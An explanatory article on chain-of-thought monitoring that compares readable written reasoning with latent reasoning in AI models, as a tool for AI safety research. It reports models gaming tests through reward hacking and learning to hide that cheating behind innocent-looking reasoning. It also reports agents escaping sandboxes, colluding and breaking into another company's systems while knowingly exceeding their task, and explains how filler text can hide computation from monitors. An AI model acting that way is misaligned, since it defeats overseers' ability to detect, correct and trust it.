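# Readable text or binding latent reasoning: a safety trade-off in the design of AI reasoning

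## What are written and latent reasoning, and when does an answer depend on either?

AI language models can work through a problem in two ways before answering. In written reasoning, or chain of thought, a model writes text for itself and reads it back as it continues. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps stay inside the model as long lists of numbers and are not written out as text.

The difference matters for safety because people can read text. Someone who reads a chain of thought may notice a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. This is one reason researchers from several laboratories urged developers, in a joint 2025 statement, to preserve readable chains of thought. But the answer may not depend on the text. The model computes its answer directly from latent states, but people cannot easily tell what those states mean.

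### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. This run from the input to one new token is called a forward pass. The model writes a paragraph by repeating this process, adding each new token to the input before the next pass.

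Within one forward pass, information only moves upward through the layers. Layer 20 can use layer 19's output but can't send anything back to layer 5. A 60-layer model therefore has 60 steps in which one result can build on another, however hard the question is. A longer prompt barely helps because, as *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains, it makes the computation wider but not deeper.

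Some problems need depth, meaning steps that must be done in sequence. One example is working out the final order of five cups after a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. You can follow the shuffles one at a time or combine neighbouring ones in pairs, but either way a longer list takes more rounds. A fixed stack of layers can only do a limited number of rounds, so beyond some length it can't finish the list.

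Writing removes the limit. Each token the top layer produces goes back into the bottom layer on the next pass, so the model can write down the order of the cups after the first shuffle, read it, apply the second shuffle, and carry on. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that this is the only route from late layers back to early ones in a transformer, the standard design for language models. In theory, the gain is large. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

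*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates written reasoning with a thought experiment. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds you lose all memory of what you have done. In each interval you can read the board and add one word, so the board is your only memory. (Real systems also keep a cache of earlier calculations, but the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens.) You would probably write down results and leave out most of the mental work between them, and you might well use abbreviations that only you understand.

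He and colleagues prove that an answer must depend on the content of the written chain when a task is too hard for a shallow computation. If the chain is replaced with anything that ignores its content, such as filler or a restatement of the question, a transformer's accuracy can be no higher than the best a shallow computation can achieve on that task, however the transformer was trained. For the cup problem, that limit is no better than guessing, on standard assumptions in complexity theory. Their small four-layer transformers solved shuffle problems of every length tested, up to 128 steps, with a chain, and dropped to chance when the chain was erased. If one forward pass can solve the task, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the answer may not depend on the chain. The theorem also holds when the chain is dishonest or unreadable.

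### Two kinds of latent reasoning

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) observes that a chain of thought is a kind of loop that adds one token on each pass. Latent reasoning also uses a loop, but it carries the model's internal activations from one pass to the next instead of written tokens.

One way to reason latently is to feed a vector back into the model in place of a word. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built at Meta that does this, called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In language mode, Coconut produces tokens as usual. In latent mode, it doesn't choose a token, but uses the last layer's output vector directly as the next input. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", it returns to language mode and writes the answer.

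Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on worked solutions in ordinary text. Then they replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so the training pushed the vectors to help produce that text, not to restate the steps they replaced. The gradual schedule was essential. A model that went straight to the final stage got 14.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, which is no better than a model with no reasoning steps (16.5 percent).

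With the full schedule, Coconut scored 34.1 percent on GSM8K using six vectors per problem, compared with 42.9 percent for written reasoning. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require a search through many linked statements, Coconut scored 97.0 percent and written reasoning 77.5 percent. As a control, Hao and colleagues trained another version on the same schedule but replaced every vector with an identical filler token. That version scored 96.6 percent on ProsQA, almost the same as Coconut, but only 24.1 percent on GSM8K. The vectors therefore seem to carry something useful in the maths problems, but the ProsQA result gives little reason to think that the answers there depend on the vectors' content.

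The other way is to repeat some of the layers. A looped model, also known as a recurrent-depth model, applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The best-known open example is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has three parts: a prelude P, a repeated block R and a coda C. Writing x for the input tokens, the computation runs:

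1. `e = P(x)`. The prelude turns the tokens into vectors.
2. `s_0` = random numbers. The internal state starts as noise.
3. `s_t = R(e, s_(t-1))` for t = 1 to T. The block takes the vectors from the prelude and the previous state, and produces a new state. It does this T times with the same weights.
4. `answer = C(s_T)`. The coda turns the last state into probabilities for the next token.

An old method for finding square roots works similarly. To find the root of e = 9, it starts with any positive guess s and repeatedly replaces it with the average of s and e/s. Starting from 1, the guesses run 5, 3.4, 3.02, and soon settle at 3. Every step must use 9, because the guess alone doesn't determine which number's root to find, but the starting guess hardly affects the result. Geiping and colleagues chose their design for much the same reasons. Feeding e into every loop and starting from noise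 encourages the state to settle in the same place regardless of its initial value.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its prelude has two layers, its repeated block has four and its coda has two. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32. At 32 loops, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

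In a looped model the coda receives only the final state, so the next token depends on that state by construction. Any transformer's next token likewise depends on its last vector. It matters more whether the earlier states carry steps of reasoning that the later ones build on, which the equations can't guarantee. In one of Huginn's failed training runs, the model learned early on to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were equally good with one loop or 32. In the successful run, the model scored 34.8 percent on GSM8K with 32 loops and zero with one when given worked examples in the prompt. This shows that the answer needs the repeated computation, but not what each repetition contributes.

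Coconut replaces the written steps with hidden ones, while Huginn loops within each forward pass and then produces an ordinary token, so it can also write a chain of thought. Press reports attribute the same arrangement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. "Neuralese" is an informal name for extended reasoning in internal states that nobody can read. The online explainer *What is neuralese?* applies the name both to designs that fully replace the written steps and to hybrids that can still write them.

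### How deep, and how much

Researchers have a measure for the amount of hidden sequential work that a design allows. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of sequential computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it by breaking the model down into elementary operations and counting the longest path between readable points. For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula:

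depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each vector and S the number of tokens in the context. The logarithms appear because adding up n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the context adds 60 to the depth, about one percent.

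A chain of thought of any length doesn't change the figure, because every token counts as a readable point and the count restarts there. Latent reasoning multiplies the figure. If a model runs its whole stack four times per token, the depth is about 20,600, above the 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues give as the maximum for open models with written reasoning. If it instead feeds back a thousand vectors in the way Coconut does, the depth passes five million. The calculation assumes that nobody can read the vectors. If a decoder could translate each one reliably, the count could arguably restart there too.

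A latent state can also hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. A state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can store up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. In Huginn, a token from the vocabulary of 65,536 conveys at most 16 bits, while a state of 5,280 sixteen-bit numbers can store up to 84,480.

These figures are upper limits, not measurements of how much a model uses. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) derives the general formula by assuming that every combination of values is available and that the model can tell them all apart. Real states are probably far more repetitive. Predictable text also carries less than its 17-bit maximum, and a model that needs more capacity in text can write more tokens.

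### Four properties that come apart

Discussions of this subject often slide between four different properties.

- Legibility is the degree to which a person, or a simpler model, can understand a reasoning trace by reading it.
- Causal dependence is the degree to which the answer changes when someone changes the reasoning and holds all else fixed.
- Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reports the considerations that produced the answer.
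- Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing and whether it is misbehaving.

Any of the four can be present without the others. Suppose Anna is dividing a restaurant bill among eight friends and quietly lowers her own share. She has a napkin to write on, and Ben, across the table, wonders whether the division is fair.

Anna might settle the shares in her head and then write out a neat column of sums that makes her own share look normal. The napkin is legible, because Ben can follow every line, but the sums played no part in the division and hide the discount. Or she might do the arithmetic on the napkin in a private shorthand because there is too much of it to keep in her head. Now the shares depend on the napkin, and changing a figure halfway down would change what people pay. But Ben can't read it, and it contains only running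 totals, not the discount she had already decided on. She might instead do everything in her head and then record it truthfully in the same shorthand, including the discount. That record is faithful, but Ben can't read it, and changing it wouldn't change the shares. Finally, the napkin might contain only doodles while Ben has the itemised receipt. He can catch her by comparing what each person ate with what each person paid, so the division is monitorable even though the napkin is useless.

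Language models show similar gaps. Levy and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a program computes a sequence of numbers, each from the ones before it, but adds ten to every number it writes down and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back. The program needs the written numbers to reach its result, but anyone who reads them literally is wrong about all of them. The thought experiment proves only that such a code could exist.

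Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that trained models can depend on written reasoning that is not faithful. They gave open models difficult medical cases and compared how often each model reached the right diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient. They counted a chain of thought as necessary only where the model had less than a one percent chance of giving that diagnosis without it. Among correct answers that met this test, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19 percent, and the models almost never acknowledged this in the text. Sex is a proper consideration in diagnosis, but an improper influence could enter in the same way. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need the text for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another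 consideration affects the answer within a single forward pass and does not appear in the text.

Whether readable reasoning can be monitored also depends on the monitor, which may misjudge text it can read. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three AI models to grade another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On the main model's analyses, the jury agreed with the human grade 42 percent of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have agreed 53 percent of the time. In one case the jury accepted a confident explanation of a memory error that could not occur. Two human graders agreed with each other moderately well, so at least some of the jury's disagreement with the human grades was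 due to its own errors.

Legibility and causal dependence are the two properties on which written and latent reasoning seem to pull in opposite directions. Together they give four cases:

| | The answer depends on the reasoning | The answer does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can read it** | Plain written working that the model needs, such as the order of the cups after each shuffle | A tidy written justification for an answer that the model would have given anyway |
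| **People cannot read it** | Internal states, or text in a private code, that carry the calculation | Meaningless filler, or loop states that the next loop ignores, as in Huginn's failed run |

Both properties come in degrees, and the same model can fall into different cells on different questions. Almost everyone would choose the top left cell, even though the medical cases show that text there can still leave out something important. The bottom right has few advantages. The dispute is over which of the other two is safer, text that anyone can read but that may not have affected the answer, or internal states that determine the answer but that people can't yet read. It is also unclear whether one model can be both readable and bound by its reasoning.

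## Why do many researchers want AI reasoning kept in readable text?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025 and revised that December, 41 researchers argue for keeping AI reasoning readable because it gives developers an unusual chance to notice that a model intends to misbehave (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and independent research groups. Four other experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed the paper. All of them spoke for themselves, so it doesn't commit any company.

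These researchers want to protect chain-of-thought monitoring. The monitor is usually a second AI model that reads the first model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the first model's action, replace it with a safer one, or ask a person to look more closely.

### Why a plan might appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues give two grounds for expecting misbehaviour to show up in writing, which they call necessity and propensity.

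Each forward pass of a standard transformer has limited depth, so on hard enough tasks the model has to use the text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues apply this to the most dangerous things a model might do, such as sabotaging research or copying itself out of its developer's control. These probably take planning and care to avoid detection, and if the planning is long enough, some of it has to appear in the text. Because models first learn from human writing, they tend to use words in their ordinary senses, so people can usually follow what they write.

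Although some of the reasoning must be in the text, the incriminating part could be short enough to fit inside a forward pass, as the influence of the patient's sex did in the medical cases. Korbak and colleagues accept this and also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

Propensity is a model's habit of writing out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. This habit comes partly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely in future. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't reward the reasoning for looking polite or harmless. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning just before cheating. By contrast, when a user asks an older chat model to "think step by step", the model writes its reasoning after training that rewarded everything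 it wrote for looking helpful.

A model may write out its reasoning because it has to (necessity) or out of habit (propensity). The habit is easier to lose, since a penalty on long reasoning or the model's awareness that someone is reading might remove it. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far. The distinction matters for latent reasoning because extra latent depth directly weakens necessity, by letting the model do more before it has to write, but needn't remove the habit of writing.

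### Catching cheats during training

In March 2025, OpenAI published the best-known evidence that reading a model's reasoning is useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored OpenAI's then most advanced model during training. The model had to write code that passed a set of automatic tests. It found two general ways to pass without doing the work: ending the program before all the tests had run, and triggering an error that made the testing software skip them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Both tricks soon spread to nearly every training task.

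Baker and colleagues compared two monitors. Both were GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one they monitored, with the same instructions to look for cheating. One saw only the monitored model's actions and final outputs, while the other also saw its reasoning. The researchers searched the code for telltale commands to identify which runs contained the two tricks.

| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall detection rate | Share of flags that were one of the two tricks |
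|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

With access to the reasoning, the monitor missed 5 percent of the cheating instead of 40 percent. Its slightly lower figure in the last column doesn't necessarily mean more false alarms. The monitors were looking for any kind of cheating, but the comparison counted flags for kinds it wasn't measuring as mistakes. When Baker and colleagues inspected bursts of these other flags by hand, they often found real cheating specific to one problem, such as reading the expected answers from the test files.

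A weak model can monitor readable reasoning because an intention is often easier to recognise than the act. For example, a monitor can easily understand "Let me try to skip some of the unit tests", but it may miss the code change that does this in a long series of edits. This is encouraging if people will one day have to supervise models more capable than any monitor they trust.

However, the detection rates come from an easy case. A text search could find both tricks afterwards, and the researchers spotted the early exits at about the same time as the monitor did. Both monitors may have missed subtler cheating, and nobody knows how much. Skipping a test also takes little thought, so the model probably described it out of habit rather than necessity. If so, the result is evidence for propensity, the less dependable of the two grounds.

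### Putting a number on monitorability

To tell whether a new model is harder to monitor than the last, researchers need a common measure. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in December 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes their 13 evaluations, which cover 24 test environments and fall into three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question. Researchers run the question with and without the hint to see whether it affects the model's behaviour. The monitor has to detect that influence from the reasoning.
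- Process evaluations use problems that have only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of several theorems. Experts list the routes in advance, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations ask the monitor to predict something about the output that researchers can check separately, such as whether a piece of code cheats its tests.

The main score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, multiplies two rates:

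g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it leaves unflagged. The score is the product of the two. Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that never flags a run is right 95 percent of the time, but it scores zero because its sensitivity is zero. Flagging every run also scores zero, and flagging by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags 45 of the 50 cheating runs and clears 760 of the 950 honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

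That last monitor would still raise 190 false alarms alongside its 45 real ones. When misbehaviour is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it scores well. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false positives can still be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again.

The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a more capable monitor can get more information from the same text. It also doesn't suit every test. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applied six of the evaluations to 12 models, reports only sensitivity for the process evaluations.

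Monitorability scores rose as models reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. A notable exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found little overall change, with some improvement early on.

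Model size also affected how easily a model could be monitored. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. Guan and colleagues trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training a hundredfold. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model means losing some capability and spending more on computing, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". However, the researchers trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well.

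The researchers also got more text for monitors by asking models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning had been short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up and not the new reasoning that led to it. The models were evidently less open in their replies than in their reasoning.

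All these tests are staged, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. The tests also become less informative as models improve, because researchers can't tell whether a monitor catches cheating if the model hardly ever cheats.

### Reading the reasoning after an incident

Written reasoning also helps people investigate incidents when monitoring has failed or nobody was monitoring. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts such investigations as part of oversight, alongside audits before release and monitoring during use. The largest example so far, involving about 700 AI agents, came in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the agents got out of their isolated environments, began to work together without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

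Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

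According to their transcripts, about 60 of the 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour mainly wanted to learn about the scoring of their test. This is a more specific explanation than the obvious guess, that they wanted to steal the answers. Many agents had several motives. Of the 100, 97 expressed an interest in the software that would score them, 89 expressed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

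Readable reasoning can help researchers see why AI agents acted as they did, as in the break-in described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many agents already had the correct answer, in some cases for days, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their results. Without the reasoning, it would have been hard to see why an agent with the right answer kept going.

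The transcripts also showed that agents often recognised they were exceeding their task. In the samples METR examined, no agent concluded that the break-in was an intended part of the test. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. This matters for prevention because clearer instructions might help a model that has misunderstood its limits but would do much less to stop one that knowingly exceeds them.

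METR then searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, none of which sent an alert. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A log of actions could not have shown this, because an agent that considers alerting a human and decides against it leaves the same log as one that never considers it.

Some of the details may be unreliable. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. That model had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents involved. The copies made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and METR did not have time to check the counts of motives closely. Some of the reasoning was so compressed that the investigators could not tell what parts of it meant. Experiments on unfaithful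 reasoning have also found that the motive a model writes down may not be the one that drove it. However, the agents' messages to one another support the main finding, since much of their joint work was about the scorer.

OpenAI already had monitors that read reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors for its review using what it learned from the incident. An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. One team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages for each other in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. An ordinary security alert about unusual use of credentials finally exposed the activity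 on 19 July.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### How the text could stop being useful

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile and describe several ways developers might lose it by accident. One is more reinforcement learning. If only the final answer earns a reward, nothing keeps the reasoning in good English, and with enough training it may become unreadable to people.

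Another is training the reasoning itself, for example to be shorter or to leave out offensive content. Baker and colleagues tested an especially tempting version of this. They trained a less advanced model on coding tasks in which it could cheat by editing the tests, and at first they rewarded only success. The model cheated more and more, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. By late in training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost all of the cheating.

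They then lowered the model's reward when the monitor flagged cheating in its reasoning. At first, the model became more capable without cheating more than before. With further training, it still cheated at a significant rate but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to avoid rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself, even if the model performs somewhat worse.

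Pressure can also reach the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Even fixing the flaws that a monitor reveals could favour kinds of cheating that the monitor can't see, over several training runs. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this but thought it possible.

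Latent-reasoning architectures pose a different threat, because they reduce what people can see even without any pressure on the text. Korbak and colleagues cite the papers behind Coconut and Huginn, and warn that such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". They ask researchers to find out how much monitorability these designs lose, and whether a hybrid that reasons partly in text could keep some of it, but they don't call for a ban. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* later suggested that companies report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models.

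### One layer among several

Researchers who want reasoning kept in readable text don't think readability is enough to ensure safety. When a task doesn't require written reasoning, a chain of thought that shows nothing wrong is weak evidence that a model is safe, and Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of security. They expect the problem to grow as models learn to do more in their internal states, and they think future models may deliberately disguise what they write. They therefore recommend monitoring chains of thought only as an addition to other safety work.

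An extra layer adds more protection when it doesn't miss the same cases as the others. Two monitors that each miss one case in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same cases.

Korbak and colleagues ask fairly little of developers. Developers should create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a new model's testing), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But it might accept a small drop in monitorability if training the reasoning directly made the model much better behaved. A developer that chooses an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought should explain the decision in the system card. Korbak and colleagues take no position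 on whether users should see the reasoning, since publishing it could create pressure to make it look respectable.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, makes similar recommendations in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The paper describes monitoring as one important layer of defence that cannot replace the others. It goes further than the 2025 statement on architecture, recommending that developers, all else equal, prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps until tools for interpreting internal states can offer similar insight. In January 2026, the Forum judged that these tools could not yet do so. If they improve enough, much of the reason for preferring text would disappear.

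Some of these requests have had an effect. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes efforts to build such tests outside the large laboratories, and OpenAI now publishes even unfavorable results. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* still calls preserving monitorability a core research goal, but OpenAI released the model anyway. The 2025 statement permits this because it recommends that developers weigh monitorability against other factors and sets no minimum.

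## How much does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor only if the text is connected to what the model does. Researchers test this connection in two main ways. Some edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which measures causal dependence. Others add an influence to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, which measures faithfulness. In most of these experiments, the connection was weakest where the model could have answered without written reasoning.

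### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter chat model reason through questions from eight multiple-choice tests, then altered its written reasoning. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

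On one question, the model's answer clearly depended on its written reasoning. In the question, 30 percent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2 percent of the population has at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

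On some tasks, the model's answer often didn't depend on its written reasoning. On three sets of school science questions, its answer after full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning less than 10 percent of the time. On a set of algebra problems, the two differed more than 60 percent of the time. Without reasoning, the model got between 82 and 96 percent of the science questions right, but only 28 percent of the algebra problems.

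However, answers sometimes depended heavily on the written reasoning even when it barely improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but algebra was the only test where answers depended more on the text.

Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues also tested the models on sums, and found that they depended less on their reasoning as the models grew and as the sums got easier.

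Two further experiments tested whether the text helped in ways a reader couldn't see. In one, a second model reworded the reasoning, which should have destroyed any code hidden in the phrasing, but accuracy barely changed. In the other, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no benefit over answering immediately, so the model wasn't just using the extra tokens as room for hidden calculation.

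### Calculating behind meaningless text

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) soon contradicted the result with dots. It describes a very small transformer, with 34 million parameters, trained on a puzzle that dots could help with. The model saw a list of short digit strings and had to decide whether any three of them added up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. It reached 100 percent accuracy with dots between the question and the answer, but did poorly without them, even after five times as much training.

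The dots help because each one gives the model another position where it can calculate. At one dot it can add the first and second strings, at the next dot the first and third, and so on, all at the same time. The next layer checks whether some other string completes any of these pairs, and the last position collects the result. The dots are identical, so the text doesn't show which pairs the model has checked.

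Like a longer prompt, dots let the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, so they can't replace written steps on a problem such as following the shuffled cups. They were also hard to learn to use. The small model learned only when its training included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent pieces. Training on solutions in which each step built on the last did not work.

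Some large models now benefit from dots without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models on small systems of equations. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31 to 61 percent and that of Kimi K2 from 18 to 36 percent. Gains were smaller on other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, filler raised its accuracy only from 21 to 24 percent. A later model, Kimi K2.5, also benefited from filler it produced itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from about 29 to 46 percent when it wrote out 25 counting tokens before answering.

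Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the calculations behind the dots. They took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, and copied the model's stored calculations at the dots from one problem into the other. On average, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the tokens the model might produce next. Copying the calculations changed the model's answer in 35 percent of pairs, but the model gave the first problem's answer in only 6 percent. The answers therefore depended partly on the calculations stored at the dots, though the dots themselves had no content that could affect the answers.

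Dots look suspicious, but Pfau and colleagues point out that any undemanding text, such as a repetition of the question, could serve the same purpose. A long, innocent-looking chain of thought could therefore give a model room for calculations that the words don't describe, if those calculations can run in parallel.

### When the answer settles

The chat model of 2023 wrote about four sentences per question, while current reasoning models may write hundreds. Much of that text may not affect the answer, even when the reasoning as a whole does. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three open models after each sentence and recorded which answer the model would give at that point and how confident it was. They kept only cases where reasoning had made a large difference to the result.

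Confidence in the answer usually jumped at a single sentence, called the commitment boundary, and stayed high afterwards. The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the text for Google's Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models often kept questioning and rechecking their answers after this point, although the answers were no longer likely to change. A person reading those passages would think the answer was still undecided.

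The researchers then corrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard competition maths by changing some of the numbers. When they altered 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when they altered the same share after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the first case they also removed the later text, where the model might have corrected itself. Altering half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28 percent of the answers, perhaps because the model often restates its result near the end.

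*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that the gap depends on the task. It compares three ways of predicting the final answer at each point in the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The first uses a probe, a small decoder trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activations. The second makes the model stop reasoning and answer immediately. The third uses a separate AI monitor, which reads the text so far and judges whether the model has indicated an answer yet.

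On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often identify the answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, both began near chance and improved at roughly the same rate. Boppana and colleagues scored the difference between the two methods' rates of improvement. A score of zero means the monitor, which reads the text, improved as fast as the probe.

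| Model | Recall questions, probe vs. monitor | Graduate science, probe vs. monitor | Recall questions, forced answer vs. monitor | Graduate science, forced answer vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The probe comparison tests faithfulness, meaning whether the text reports the answer the model already favours. The forced answers also test causal dependence, meaning whether the model needed the remaining text. On the harder questions, both gaps almost vanished for DeepSeek-R1, but about half of each remained for GPT-OSS, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that the text reports the model's answer as soon as the model favours it. A delay isn't necessarily deceptive, since people also explain their reasons before stating a conclusion they reached at once.

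Boppana and colleagues found that moments of backtracking and sudden realisation appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed large shifts. This can be true alongside the empty rechecking that Scalena and colleagues observed, although the two findings seem to conflict. Hesitant language may indicate that the model was uncertain at some point while answering, but not when its answer changed. Boppana and colleagues' results on the timing were inconsistent.

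Even when a chain of thought is clear and the answer depends on it, readers can also have trouble telling which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step moved the model towards or away from its answer, and tested whether the text alone showed this. It did so reasonably well when the final answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

### Slipping in a hint

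Faithfulness experiments change the question and leave the reasoning unedited. In an early experiment from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples containing a bias, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the models' answers followed the bias, but their explanations gave other reasons and never mentioned it.

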